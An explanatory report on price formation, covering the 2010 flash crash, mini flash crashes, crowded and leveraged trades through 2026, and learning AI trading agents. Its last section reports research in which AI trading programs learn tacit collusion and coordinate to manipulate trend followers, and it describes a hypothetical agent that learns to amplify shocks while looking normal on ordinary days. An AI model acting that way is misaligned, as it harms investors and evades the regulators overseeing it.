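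The researchers also compared how each group's holdings changed with the price from second to second. The market makers' pattern changed during the crash, but the HFT accounts' pattern did not. On ordinary days, the HFT accounts made about 34 percent of immediate purchases at the best offer, by volume, but 58 percent of those that took the last 100 contracts before the offer rose. They sold in much the same way before price falls. The same behavior could move prices further in a crash. Taking the last few contracts at one price moves the market by a single step when the order book is full, but when the book is nearly empty, the next waiting order may be much further away.

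Shortly before the pause, the HFT accounts quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that HFT firms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The published article concludes only that these firms did not significantly change how they managed their holdings.

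In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the US Department of Justice charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with 22 counts, including fraud and market manipulation. Encyclopedia.pub, an online reference site, reports that the charges included the use of spoofing algorithms, which place orders that the trader intends to cancel. It also reports that Sarao had placed orders for thousands of E-mini contracts just before the crash. False offers to sell could have led programs that read the order book to lower their bids. This would add a cause to the official account without replacing it, because the shortage of buyers appears in the exchange's records.

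Regulators took months to explain the crash. Five days after it, Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that the agency could not point to a single cause. Her staff had to examine more than 17 million share trades from one hour, and the joint report did not appear until the end of September.

### An all-machine phase

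Much smaller events of this kind happen often. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched share prices from several exchanges between 2006 and 2011 for what later researchers call ultrafast extreme events. An event counted if the price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 percent in total, within 1.5 seconds. Our manufacturer's shares would meet this definition if they dropped from €40.00 to €39.60 in ten consecutive falls within half a second. They found 18,520 events, some of which lasted only 25 milliseconds.

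The sizes of events that lasted at least a second followed a power law, as price changes over longer periods tend to. The power law abruptly stopped fitting when the researchers included events below a certain duration, which they put at 950 milliseconds for rises and 650 for falls. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues concluded that below these limits the market enters an all-machine phase, in which people can no longer influence the price.

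They explained the change with a model of N traders who all watch the last m price moves, each recorded only as up or down. Every trader has a few strategies and uses whichever has worked best recently. The market contains 2^(m+1) different strategies, so the important quantity is

η = 2^(m+1) / N

When η is above one, there are more strategies than traders, and few traders make the same choice. When it is below one, many traders use the same strategy and buy or sell together. Johnson and colleagues associate this crowded case with the fastest trading, because a program that must respond in milliseconds has to be simple and can't use much past information.

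The formulas give larger price swings when traders have fewer strategies to choose from. If 1,000 traders each look at the last 11 price moves, there are 4,096 strategies and the standard deviation of price changes is about 27 units. If the same traders look at only the last three moves, there are 16 strategies and the standard deviation is at least 144 units.

The model shows that crowding could cause sudden jumps, but it does not establish that crowding caused the observed ones. Johnson and colleagues did not measure anyone's strategy or memory, and they had no data on who traded. They accept that there may be other explanations and that choosing between them may require knowing who traded. The argument from reaction times also has a gap, because a person can start an event that is over in 25 milliseconds by sending one large market order. Ten fills of that order, each at a higher price,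 can meet the definition of such an event even if no program reacted to another.

### Large orders or empty order books

In *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017) tested whether fast programs reacting to one another caused 5,529 such events in S&P 500 stocks in 2007 and 2008. They reasoned that a chain of programs would move the best bid or offer in many small steps, while one big order would move it in a single jump. In 57 percent of falls and 60 percent of rises, a single jump moved the price by at least 0.5 percent. In 40 percent of falls and 45 percent of rises, one jump met the 0.8 percent minimum for an event. They concluded that most of the events were caused by large market orders, which people as well as programs can send.

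Their timestamps were accurate only to one second, so they had to space the trades within each second evenly. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) repeated the analysis with much finer timestamps. It used 100 heavily traded American stocks in each of two years, with 81 stocks in both samples. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| Sample | Events | Events per stock per year |
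|---|---|---|
| 2007–08, 478 stocks | 5,529 | 5.8 |
| 2014, 100 stocks | 526 | 5.3 |
| 2021, 100 stocks | 1,461 | 14.6 |
| 2021 without 28 January | 969 | 9.7 |

A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, during a short squeeze, in which a rising price forces traders who had bet on a fall to buy shares back. American Airlines alone had 444 events that day. Even without that day, the 2021 rate was almost twice the 2014 rate, but two separate years can't establish a trend. The 2007–08 figure is only loosely comparable, because Braun and colleagues counted simultaneous falls of one stock on three exchanges as three events. In futures, a CFTC staff study (2018) of 2.2 billion transactions in 16 contracts from 2012 to 2017 found that sharp price moves had not become consistently more frequent or more intense.

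Henrichs and colleagues again found large single jumps in many events, but the data did not support the idea that the orders were unusually large. The biggest jumps tended to come with small trading volumes, so the orders were large only relative to those waiting in the book. The spread also began to widen before the events. Most events occurred just after the main session opened at 9:30 a.m. or after it closed at 4:00 p.m., when order books are filling up or emptying.

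The researchers therefore think gaps in liquidity are a more likely cause than chains of machine reactions. Joulin and colleagues suspected that such gaps also cause one-minute jumps. If traders have cancelled nearly all the bids for the manufacturer's shares between €40.00 and €39.60, a sale of a few hundred shares can lower the price by 1 percent, whoever places the order. Gaps would also explain why Goldman Sachs had 124 events in 2008 and Apple only nine, since Braun and colleagues saw many empty price levels in Goldman's order book and few in Apple's. Johnson and colleagues had noticed that the ten stocks with the most events were all financial institutions, and suspected a link to the financial crisis. Thin order books in bank shares may be a simpler explanation.

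Henrichs and colleagues go further and argue that the mix of people and machines doesn't matter, because the events looked similar in all three periods. This is harder to accept because, by the estimates they cite, HFT's share of American trading peaked in 2008 and 2009, so none of the samples comes from a market without much fast trading. The data also don't show who cancelled the orders. If one market maker's program withdraws its bids because another's just did, machines have reacted to each other without a trade. The evidence counts against long chains of small trades as the usual cause, but it is much less informative about chains of cancellations.

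### Whether the price comes back

Both studies measured recovery by comparing the price some trades later with the price at the end of the event:

recovery ratio = (price at end − later price) / (price at end − price at start)

If the shares fall from €40.00 to €39.60 and then rise to €39.92, they have regained 80 percent of the fall, so the ratio is 0.8. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of events had almost recovered after a single trade. But within 100 trades fewer than 40 percent had recovered completely, while about 30 percent had regained less than a fifth of the move. In 2014 and 2021, too, most prices stayed near their extreme at first, and the next 50 to 100 trades largely determined whether they recovered almost fully or only in part.

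An immediate recovery suggests that the price move was an accident, because news about the company would have had a lasting effect. Moves without an immediate recovery are harder to interpret. Some prices may have moved for a good reason, and others may have recovered later, because a hundred trades in a popular share may take only seconds.

### When many stocks fall at once

Researchers can use records that identify HFT firms to check whether these firms make such moves worse. In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (2018), Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues used Nasdaq records from 2008 and 2009 to study extreme price moves, which Henrichs and colleagues describe as the largest 0.1 percent of price changes over ten seconds. When one stock moved sharply, HFT firms on balance supplied liquidity, for instance by buying during a fall. When several stocks moved sharply at the same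 time, the firms took more liquidity than they supplied. The study found little evidence that the firms had caused the moves.

The difference probably arises because market makers limit their total risk. A firm can buy one falling stock while its other positions stay small. If it is buying 200 falling stocks at once, the possible losses add up, and it may have to stop buying or start selling. Fast traders may therefore be dependable in the frequent small events but not in the rare large ones, when people need buyers most.

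This fits what happened to individual shares on 6 May 2010. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how many firms that normally supplied liquidity held back after price moves exceeded the safety limits in their own systems. Some brokers that usually filled their customers' orders themselves sent most of them to the exchanges instead. Each decision may have been sensible for the firm that made it, but together they left hardly any buyers for the sell orders.

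### Who traded at the wrong price

Many market makers still had stub quotes in the book, placeholder bids as low as a cent that they never expected anyone to reach. Once the real bids were gone, the exchanges matched market orders to sell against these placeholders. According to CME Group, shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had stopped falling. Schapiro thought people would probably have prevented such trades, while the automated systems followed their instructions.

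Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those at 2:40. Many came from private individuals, some of whom had placed stop-loss orders to protect against large losses. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel all trades that far from the 2:40 prices.

Trades whose prices had moved less than the cutoff stood. If a share last traded at $40 before 2:40, a sale at $15 was void, but someone who sold at $17 lost $23 a share even if the price was back at $40 by the close. Procter & Gamble fell by about 37 percent, so nobody who sold it at the bottom got their shares back under this rule.

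Cancellation could also hurt buyers. Suppose a trader bought that share at $15 and resold it at $20. The exchange would cancel the purchase but not the sale, and the trader would owe a share he no longer had. A committee that advised the SEC and CFTC thought uncertainty about which trades would stand had made matters worse, since some fast traders withdraw when they are unsure and others sell.

The day's closing prices hardly reflected the crash. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down 3.9 percent at 2:42 and 9.2 percent at 2:47, but closed down only 3.2 percent. Exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade all day, calculated their end-of-day values as usual, although more than a quarter of them had briefly lost over half their market price. Anyone who bought or sold an ordinary mutual fund at that day's closing value avoided the worst prices.

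The smaller events cost most investors little. If the manufacturer's shares drop 40 cents for half a second, a fund that sells 200 at the bottom loses €80. But a saver with a stop-loss order at €39.70 may sell her whole holding, and the price may be back at €40 a few trades later. Exchanges have since introduced halts for individual stocks, which limit the largest moves but do not prevent a 1 percent drop.

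In a speech four months after the crash of 6 May 2010, Schapiro said brokers had told the SEC that individual investors had pulled back from the stock market since that day (InvestmentNews, *Stricter rules may be needed for high-frequency traders*).

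## When do similar trading strategies push prices away from value?

The company whose program sold $4.1 billion of futures on 6 May 2010 chose to sell that afternoon, but a fund that buys shares with borrowed money may be forced to sell. A fall in the shares' price can leave it with more debt than its lenders or its own risk limits allow. In a crowded trade, where many funds hold similar positions, its sales can lower prices further and force others to sell. This can go on for days and doesn't require anyone to react within milliseconds.

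### How a 2 percent fall becomes 3.2 percent

Suppose a fund owns shares worth 100. Its investors provided 20, which is its equity, and it borrowed the other 80. Its leverage, which is assets divided by equity, is five, and its managers keep it at that level. If the shares fall 2 percent, the assets drop to 98 and the equity to 18. At a leverage of five, the fund can hold only 90 in assets, so it has to sell shares worth 8.

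If each unit it sells lowers the price by 0.1 percent, the sale of 8 causes a further fall of 0.8 percent. The fund then has to sell another 2.9, which lowers the price again:

2% + 0.8% + 0.29% + 0.10% + 0.03% + … ≈ 3.2%

News about the companies may have justified the first 2 percent. The rest comes only from the fund's need to repay debt.

Each fall causes another that is m times as large, where

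m = (L − 1) × A × k

L is leverage, A is the fund's assets, and k is how much selling one unit changes the price. In the example, m starts at 4 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.4. m acts like the branching ratio, except that it shrinks as the fund sells its assets. The table shows the total fall for a fund that starts with assets of 100.

| Leverage | Each unit sold lowers the price by 0.05% | By 0.1% | By 0.2% |
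|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| 8 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 14.0% |

High leverage and poor liquidity are much worse together than separately. In the bottom right corner, m starts at 1.4, so each fall is larger than the last until the fund has sold about a third of its shares.

Now suppose five funds hold these shares, each with assets of 20 and equity of 4. If only one of them existed, its sales would turn the 2 percent fall into a fall of about 2.2 percent, and its managers could reasonably consider the position safe. When all five sell, the fall is again 3.2 percent. To anticipate this, each fund would need to know what the others own, but funds usually keep their holdings secret.

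The example leaves out buyers. A pension fund without debts could buy the shares once they looked cheap, and the price would recover. How far the price falls and how long it stays low depend on how soon such buyers arrive.

### The quantitative funds of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that selected shares with statistical models had far larger losses than any in their records. Newspapers reported losses of between 5 and 30 percent for the month so far. Most of the funds were market-neutral, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly have affected them. They bought some shares and sold short an equal value of others, which means they sold borrowed shares that they would have to buy back later.

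The funds would not reveal their trades, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it took a position in every share i of

ωᵢ = −(Rᵢ − Rₘ) / N

where Rᵢ is the share's return on the day before, Rₘ the average return of all shares and N their number. If our manufacturer's shares fell 3 percent on a day when the average share rose 1 percent, the strategy would buy them, and it would sell short the shares that had done best. It makes money when yesterday's moves partly reverse and loses when they continue. If a large fund sells off its holdings over several days, it pushes the same shares in the same direction day after day, so the simulated strategy should lose.

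The strategy's average daily profit, before trading costs, fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.15 percent in 2006, as more money went into strategies like it. To earn as much as in 1998, a fund would have needed leverage of about 8:1 by 2006. By the definition Khandani and Lo use, this means $100 million of purchases and $100 million of short sales for every $25 million of the fund's own capital. Their simulation gives these returns:

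| Day in August 2007 | Leverage of 2:1 | Leverage of 8:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

At 8:1 leverage, the strategy lost about a quarter of its capital in three days. With daily returns compounded, a fund that kept this leverage through Friday lost about 7 percent over the four days, while a fund that halved its positions on Thursday evening lost about 16 percent because it missed half the Friday rebound.

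Khandani and Lo concluded that someone had suddenly sold at least one large market-neutral portfolio. They suspected a bank's trading desk or a fund with several strategies, which had perhaps lost money on mortgage debt and sold shares because they were easier to sell. Other funds with similar holdings then cut their positions to limit their losses, which made the losses worse. The S&P 500 rose on the 7th and 8th, so ordinary funds that only buy shares were probably not the sellers. Bad news about the companies is also an unlikely cause, given Friday's rebound. The same simulated strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia's default caused huge losses at hedge funds that traded bonds. Less money was invested in such strategies then, and they probably used less leverage.

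This evidence is indirect, and the two researchers asked readers to be sceptical of it. Their follow-up under the same main title, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, used transaction data and found two separate sell-offs, one from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and the other from the opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. It also suggests that traders who had been making markets withdrew their capital from 8 August, which would explain why prices moved so far. Portfolios built on common measures of value began to show strain in July and continued to do so until the end of 2007, despite the quick rebound on 10 August.

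### Measuring a crowd from how shares move together

Reconstructing a sell-off afterwards doesn't help an investor who wants to know whether a strategy is crowded now. Lou and Polk (2022), in *Comomentum*, looked for crowding in the momentum strategy, in which investors buy the shares that have risen most over the past year and sell short those that have fallen most. If many investors do this at once, the shares in each group should move together more than their businesses can explain.

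At the end of each month, Lou and Polk ranked American shares by their returns over the past year, leaving out the latest month, and took the top and bottom tenths. They then removed from a year of weekly returns whatever a share's industry, the whole market, company size and valuation could explain. For each share, they calculated the correlation between the remainder and that of the other shares in its group. Their measure is

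comomentum = ½ × (average correlation among winners + average correlation among losers)

Comomentum averaged 0.09 between 1965 and 2011 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.24. The researchers divided the months into five groups by comomentum and followed the momentum strategy for four years after each month. The table gives the strategy's average monthly return.

| Time after the shares were ranked | Least crowded fifth of months | Most crowded fifth of months |
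|---|---|---|
| First year | +0.88% | −0.18% |
| Second year | +0.24% | −0.84% |
| Third and fourth years | +0.08% | +0.07% |

After uncrowded months, winners kept outperforming losers and their gains did not reverse, as we would expect if prices had reacted too slowly to news and momentum traders had helped them catch up. After crowded months, winners lagged behind losers for two years, which suggests that traders had pushed prices too far. The two cases differ by a total of more than 25 percentage points over those two years. Sudden losses were also more common after crowded months. In the following three months, the strategy lost more than 1 percent on 22.5 percent of days, compared with 8.4 percent after uncrowded months.

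Shares could also move together because of shared news that the corrections missed. But comomentum did not predict reversals between 1927 and 1964, when institutions owned few shares, and it predicted them much better for shares with high institutional ownership. Both results fit crowding by professional investors. Lou and Polk accept that some unknown kind of risk could still explain the pattern.

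If that is right, Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues underestimate the noise in share prices, because their estimate leaves out errors that last longer than 15 trading days.

### Volatility products and borrowed yen

Some funds have to trade because of promises to their own investors. Before February 2018, investors had put billions of dollars into exchange-traded products linked to futures on the VIX, an index of how volatile option traders expect the S&P 500 to be. Inverse products promised the opposite of the futures' daily return, and others promised twice the return. To keep such a promise, the manager has to adjust the product's position every day by

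L × (L − 1) × E × r

where E is the product's net assets, r is the futures' return that day and L is −1 for an inverse product and 2 for a doubled one. Both values of L give 2Er. Products that bet in opposite directions therefore all have to buy when volatility rises. (With L = 5, E = 20 and r = −2%, the same formula gives the sale of 8 in the deleveraging example.) If inverse products hold $2 billion and the futures rise 30 percent, their managers have to buy $1.2 billion of futures, and those purchases can raise the price and require more purchases.

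On Friday 2 February 2018, strong American wage figures raised fears of higher interest rates. The following Monday, the S&P 500 fell 4.1 percent and the VIX rose from about 17 to 37. Managers of inverse VIX products had to buy VIX futures near the end of the day, and other traders could work out roughly how many they needed. One of the largest of these products lost more than 90 percent of its value, and its issuing bank soon closed it. The VIX fell back below 20 within two weeks, but investors in that product no longer had a position that could gain from the fall.

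In August 2024, a rise in the yen set off forced trades. Many investors had borrowed yen at very low interest rates to buy assets that paid more, a strategy known as a carry trade. The Bank of Japan raised its interest rate on 31 July, and a weak American jobs report two days later led traders to expect lower rates in the United States. As the yen rose, the loans became more expensive to repay, so investors sold assets and bought yen, which pushed the yen up further. On 5 August, the Nikkei 225 index of Japanese shares fell 12.4 percent. It rose 10.2 percent the next day and by 13 August was above its level before the crash, so little of the fall can have reflected a lasting change in what Japanese companies would earn.

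### Small losses in 2025, larger ones in 2026

Quantitative funds lost money in mid-2025 with no obvious trigger. Goldman Sachs, which lends to many hedge funds, estimated their losses at 4.2 percent between June and late July, according to MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble*. MSCI, which sells risk models to such funds, found unusual correlations between strategies that normally behave differently, especially among shares that many funds had sold short. It thought a plausible cause was that funds were closing positions many of them held. Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025) cites Goldman Sachs's description of funds losing money as they tried to leave such short positions. To close a short position, a fund has to buy the shares back, which raises the price for other funds that still need to buy them.

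Funds regained about 30 percent of July's losses in the last week of that month, according to Morgan Stanley data reported in Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025). The price errors were probably small, because at the 8:1 leverage in Khandani and Lo's simulation, a fund loses 4.2 percent if the shares it owns fall by only about 1 percent relative to those it has sold short. Anyone who follows only the main indices may also miss such errors. In early October, quantitative funds lost about 1.8 percent in four trading days while American indices reached record highs, according to Finance News Network's *Systematic Hedge Funds Face October Losses*.

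The crowded trades of 2026 involved human stockpickers at least as much as programs. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of July 2026, hedge funds had significantly increased their leverage in shares, and correlated momentum positions could deepen a fall in the shares of AI companies. The Bank had seen something similar in British government bonds that year, when hedge funds cutting their debts amplified price moves after the conflict in the Middle East began.

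Funds had already begun to cut their positions in shares when the Bank of England's report came out. Quantitative funds' average gain for the year shrank from 14.4 percent on 22 June to 10.8 percent in early July, according to CNA's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* (2026). Stockpickers lost 2.2 percent over the same weeks in crowded technology trades, and their sales brought hedge funds' leverage to its lowest level in a year. These figures do not necessarily contradict the Bank's report, which may use earlier data or a different measure. An analyst quoted in Goldman Sachs' *Are hedge funds still bullish on AI stocks* called the record selling of technology shares a "healthy reset".

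The selling resumed in the autumn, as investors worried about how much AI companies were borrowing and what they would earn on it. In October, funds that trade shares closed positions at the fastest pace in more than ten years, according to Dagens PS's *Hedgefonderna blöder efter börsraset* (2026). On 5 November, the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 6.4 percent, according to cash.ch's *Marktchaos* (2026). The Business Times' *Tech sell-off wipes out hedge fund gains, prompting layoffs and risk cuts* (2026) reports an estimated loss of more than 4 percent that day for technology funds that both buy shares and sell them short, which wiped out gains that had reached 24 percent in June. It also reports that several large funds with many separate trading teams had cut their leverage. A research firm had warned the same week that the ten largest funds of this type increasingly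 owned the same shares.

Prices did not rebound as they had in August 2007. At the end of November, the Nasdaq-100 was still about 17 percent below its October record. The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026) lists forced selling as one cause, alongside high inflation, new tariffs and doubts about AI companies' spending. Part of the fall may therefore have corrected prices that had been too high, and it may take years of company earnings to tell how much.

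### Crowds without computers

Defenders of systematic funds can reasonably reply that the funds usually bring prices closer to value and that human traders also crowd into the same trades. In Lou and Polk's results, momentum traders seem to have corrected prices in months when the strategy was uncrowded. Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy buys shares that others are selling in a hurry, which steadies prices as long as the funds that use it can keep their positions.

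Value strategies, which buy shares that are cheap relative to measures such as a company's book value, seem even safer. When Lou and Polk built a similar crowding measure for them, heavier trading predicted higher later returns. Value investors' purchases make a cheap share less cheap, which gives them less reason to buy more, whereas momentum traders' purchases raise a share's past return and so attract more momentum traders. This limits value investors' buying, but it doesn't protect a value fund from forced sales. If the fund has borrowed heavily, a lender can still make it sell a share because the share's price has fallen.

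Traders also crowded into the same strategies before software placed most orders. Comomentum predicted reversals between 1981 and 1994. In that period, the momentum strategy earned 0.80 percentage points less per month over the two years after the most crowded months than after the least crowded ones. Between 1995 and 2015, the difference was 1.11 points. The measure covers anyone who buys recent winners, with or without a program, and it rose only slightly over the whole sample. If automation had greatly increased crowding in this strategy, we would expect a steeper rise, though Lou and Polk point out that more liquid markets could have hidden some of the increase.

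### What automation adds

Automation can make investors' positions more alike. Khandani and Lo note that quantitative funds test their ideas on the same historical data and often use the same few commercial risk models, so they tend to find the same patterns and buy the same shares. But many stockpickers were trading on the same patterns too, which is partly why the quantitative funds' losses in 2007 spread to them.

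Automation also lets many funds take similar positions in thousands of shares at once. Following the simulated strategy in 1995 would have meant adjusting positions in almost 4,800 shares every day, which nobody could do by hand. A fund with the right software can sell such a portfolio within a morning, before investors who might buy the shares have worked out why they are falling.

Fixed rules can force traders to act immediately. On 5 February 2018, the managers of volatility products had to buy that day at almost any price, whereas a person with the same position and no debts could have waited until the following week. But a lender who demands repayment leaves a human fund manager just as little choice. Khandani and Lo blamed the 2007 losses more on the sudden liquidation of a large portfolio than on the failure of any algorithm. Leverage and similar holdings seem to be enough to cause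 such a sell-off, while automation mainly makes it faster and spreads it across more shares.

### Days for forced sales, years for slow crowds

Forced sales tend to push prices away from value only briefly. Once the funds have reduced their debts, they stop selling, and investors with cash have a reason to buy. Most of the simulated losses of August 2007 reversed in one day, and Japanese shares took about a week to recover in August 2024. These errors last far longer than the ones fast programs cause within seconds, but most savers who don't trade on those days lose little.

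The pricing errors that follow crowded momentum trading take about two years to disappear. They build up gradually while the strategy is making money, so investors have little reason to suspect a problem. In the year before stocks were ranked as winners or losers, the gap between the two groups' returns was about 2.6 percentage points a month larger in the most crowded months than in the least crowded ones. A saver who buys the winners when momentum trading is crowded overpays on average, even if she never sells in a panic.

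## Do algorithms that learn change how prices form?

The quantitative funds that lost money in August 2007 traded on rules their staff had written and could look up afterwards. An AI trading agent instead learns or plans its own strategy. Its owner sets a goal, such as profit within a risk limit, and may not know in advance how the program will pursue it. This raises the questions of whether such agents bring information into prices as well as competing traders do, and whether anyone can find out why an agent traded.

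### What the owner can know

Suppose a fund's program buys the 10% of stocks with the lowest prices relative to book value. The manager can rerun the rule on the same data and get the same list. She knows exactly why the program bought each stock, even if she doesn't know why the rule makes money.

Simple statistical models are almost as easy to check, because their owner can read the weight given to each input. Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in the speech *Monsters in the deep?* that a Dutch regulator had found that trading firms mostly used such models. The firms fed them data on order books, recent trends and volatility, but not on fundamentals.

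Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward. One basic version, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimate Q of how profitable each possible order is in each situation. After every trade it updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × best Q in the next situation)

Here s is the situation, a is the order, r is the profit just earned, α is the weight on the latest result, and γ is the weight on future profits. The program usually picks the order with the highest Q and occasionally tries another at random. Its owner chose the reward and can look up every number in the table, but the numbers show only how profitable each order has been, not why. If there are too many situations for a table, a neural network estimates Q, and the owner learns most by giving it test cases and watching its orders.

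An agent built on a large language model can read a company's report, choose an order and write a paragraph explaining its choice. It can do this without ever having traded, because it draws on the text it learned from. The agent's owner can read its instructions, the documents it used and its explanation, but can't see directly from these how the model got from the documents to the order.

### How programs can learn to collude

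In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2024), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated markets in which several learning programs trade on the same information. The programs had no instruction to collude, but Hall reports that in some of the markets they earned almost as much as a full cartel would have.

A small example shows how much the programs could gain. Two of them have information that the manufacturer's shares, now at €40, are worth €42. The price rises by €0.20 for every 10,000 shares bought, and all orders in a round trade at the same final price.

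| Orders | Price | First program's profit | Second program's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete (33,333 shares each) | €41.33 | €22,200 | €22,200 |
| Both hold back (25,000 shares each) | €41.00 | €25,000 | €25,000 |
| Only the first holds back (25,000 and 37,500 shares) | €41.25 | €18,750 | €28,100 |

Both programs earn more if they both hold back, but each can gain by buying more while the other holds back. In a single round, neither would therefore show restraint. Over many rounds, both can keep holding back if a large order in one round leads to competition in the next. The second program gains about €3,100 by buying more and loses about €2,800 in each later round in which both compete, so two such rounds are enough to make buying more unprofitable.

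The programs can infer each other's orders from the price without seeing them. If orders from uninformed traders typically move the price by only 5 cents, a jump to €41.25 instead of €41.00 is easy to spot. A Q-learning program whose table includes the last price can learn to trade small after a normal price and large after a suspiciously high one. Hall reports that in markets with little noise, the simulated traders learned such "price-trigger" strategies without anyone programming in the threat of large trades.

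### Collusion by shared caution

This doesn't work in a noisy market. If uninformed orders typically move the price by €1, nobody can tell whether an extra 25 cents came from a rival. The simulated traders also earned high profits there, but they did so by learning to trade too cautiously.

The update rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the first program is holding back, and the second has correctly learned that a large order earns €28,100 on average and a small one €25,000. Then a very bad round, which occurs about once in 15, produces a loss of €28,100 on the large order. With α at 0.1 and future profits left out, the estimate for the large order drops to about €22,500. The program now favors the small order, and the estimate for the large one can't recover until the program tries it again. A lucky round does less lasting damage, because the program keeps placing the large order and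 later results correct the estimate.

A program can also return to large orders after bad luck with small ones. But the results of large orders vary more, so over time the program tends to get stuck on small ones. If all the programs learn by a similar method, they share this bias and together trade less than competing traders would.

Either route makes prices worse. According to Hall, Dou and co-authors found that prices became less informative and markets less liquid. In the example, the price covers half the distance to the true value when the programs collude and two-thirds when they compete. If the true value has a standard deviation of €2 and noise moves the price by €1, the price resolves 50 percent of the uncertainty about value under collusion and 64 percent under competition. This calculation keeps the effect of each order on the price fixed, whereas a real market maker would adjust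 it. Traders have as much information as before, but the programs put less of it into the price.

Unlike back-running, collusion raises the return on research for the group's members, at least at first. The higher return might pay for more research, although the group would still hold back much of what it learned.

### Planning agents and trend followers

In these simulations, the programs keep the price too close to where it started. Agents that plan several moves ahead might deliberately push the price away from value. Dou and Goldstein's more recent research shows how informed AI traders could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy after prices rise, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026). The programs did not communicate. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of *Financial Times* reporting, describes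 them as drifting into manipulation by repeatedly reacting to one another's trades.

Suppose two programs know the manufacturer's shares are worth €40, the current price. Together they buy 50,000 shares at an average of €40.50, which lifts the price to €41. Trend followers buy 40,000 shares for every euro the price has risen, and their purchases lift the price to €41.80. The programs then sell all their shares at an average of €41.30, for a profit of €40,000. The trend followers have paid an average of €41.40 for shares worth €40.

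In this example, the programs have a reason to act together even without a threat. If only one bought 25,000 shares, the price would rise half as far and attract half as many trend followers, and that program would make €10,000. When both buy, each makes €20,000. If one sold before the trend followers arrived, both would make much less.

Human speculators can do the same, and momentum investors have pushed prices too far for decades. The planning agents would add a group of traders who know the price is wrong and profit from making the error larger. Anyone trying to explain the price rise would see heavy buying by well-informed traders and might reasonably conclude that the company had good news.

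### Hall's Val and Flo

In May 2024, Hall used the earlier simulations to support a broader argument, which he presented as a thought experiment about the future built around two imaginary neural networks.

"Val" estimates fundamental value and trades on the difference from the price. If it does this better than people, investors move their money to it and human competitors leave. Hall saw this happen in very fast trading, where he once competed to react first to employment figures. Prices might become more accurate, but he worries that the market would also become more brittle. Image-recognition networks have labelled a panda as a gibbon with high confidence after a change to the picture that was invisible to people. Similarly, a tiny change in prices might flip Val's signal from "buy" to "strong sell", and its managers couldn't easily tell whether the new signal was an error or a real discovery.

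Many copies of Val could also make the same mistake at the same time. Hall accepts that different networks trained on different data might be as diverse as human traders, but he expects firms to converge on whichever design works best. The result would resemble crowding among conventional funds, except that no one would have chosen the trade.

Whether a fund suffers a run might depend on the type of agent investing in it. In a hypothetical fund, investors who leave today get €100 a unit, while those who stay get €104 if fewer than half leave and €90 if more do, because the fund then has to sell assets cheaply. Leaving is the better choice if the chance of a mass exit is above about 29 percent. Twenty separately trained Q-learning programs may act differently because each has learned from its own history, and one that has been through a run may leave at every sign of trouble. If the investors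 are instead twenty copies of one language model reading the same news, they may all put the chance at 25 percent and stay, or all put it at 32 percent and leave, so a single sentence in the news could decide whether there is a run.

"Flo" predicts other traders' orders and does not consider an asset's value. Hall expects agents like it to collude, and fears that one might learn that it profits most when markets are unstable. It would then have an incentive to amplify a shock, and its trading on ordinary days would not reveal this. Human traders have the same incentive, but laws against market abuse restrain them. Hall suggests training agents on the regulators' rule book and testing whether they follow it or have only learned to avoid getting caught.

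By October 2025, Hall had told members of parliament that the Bank of England so far saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, the journalist Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In November 2026, he warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

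### How far firms let AI trade

Few firms have given AI agents this much freedom. The best recent figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (October 2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British markets regulator. Eighty percent of respondents used AI agents, but only 2 percent gave any of them broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Most agents recommended actions that people then decided on and carried out. Fewer than 10 percent of respondents expected agents to execute trades, even counting planned uses. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades, according to 凤凰网.

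These are firms' descriptions of themselves. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the detailed answers come from 105 firms and do not represent the whole sector. The word "agent" may also exclude some relevant programs, because a trading firm could use reinforcement learning to time its orders and not think of the result as an AI agent.

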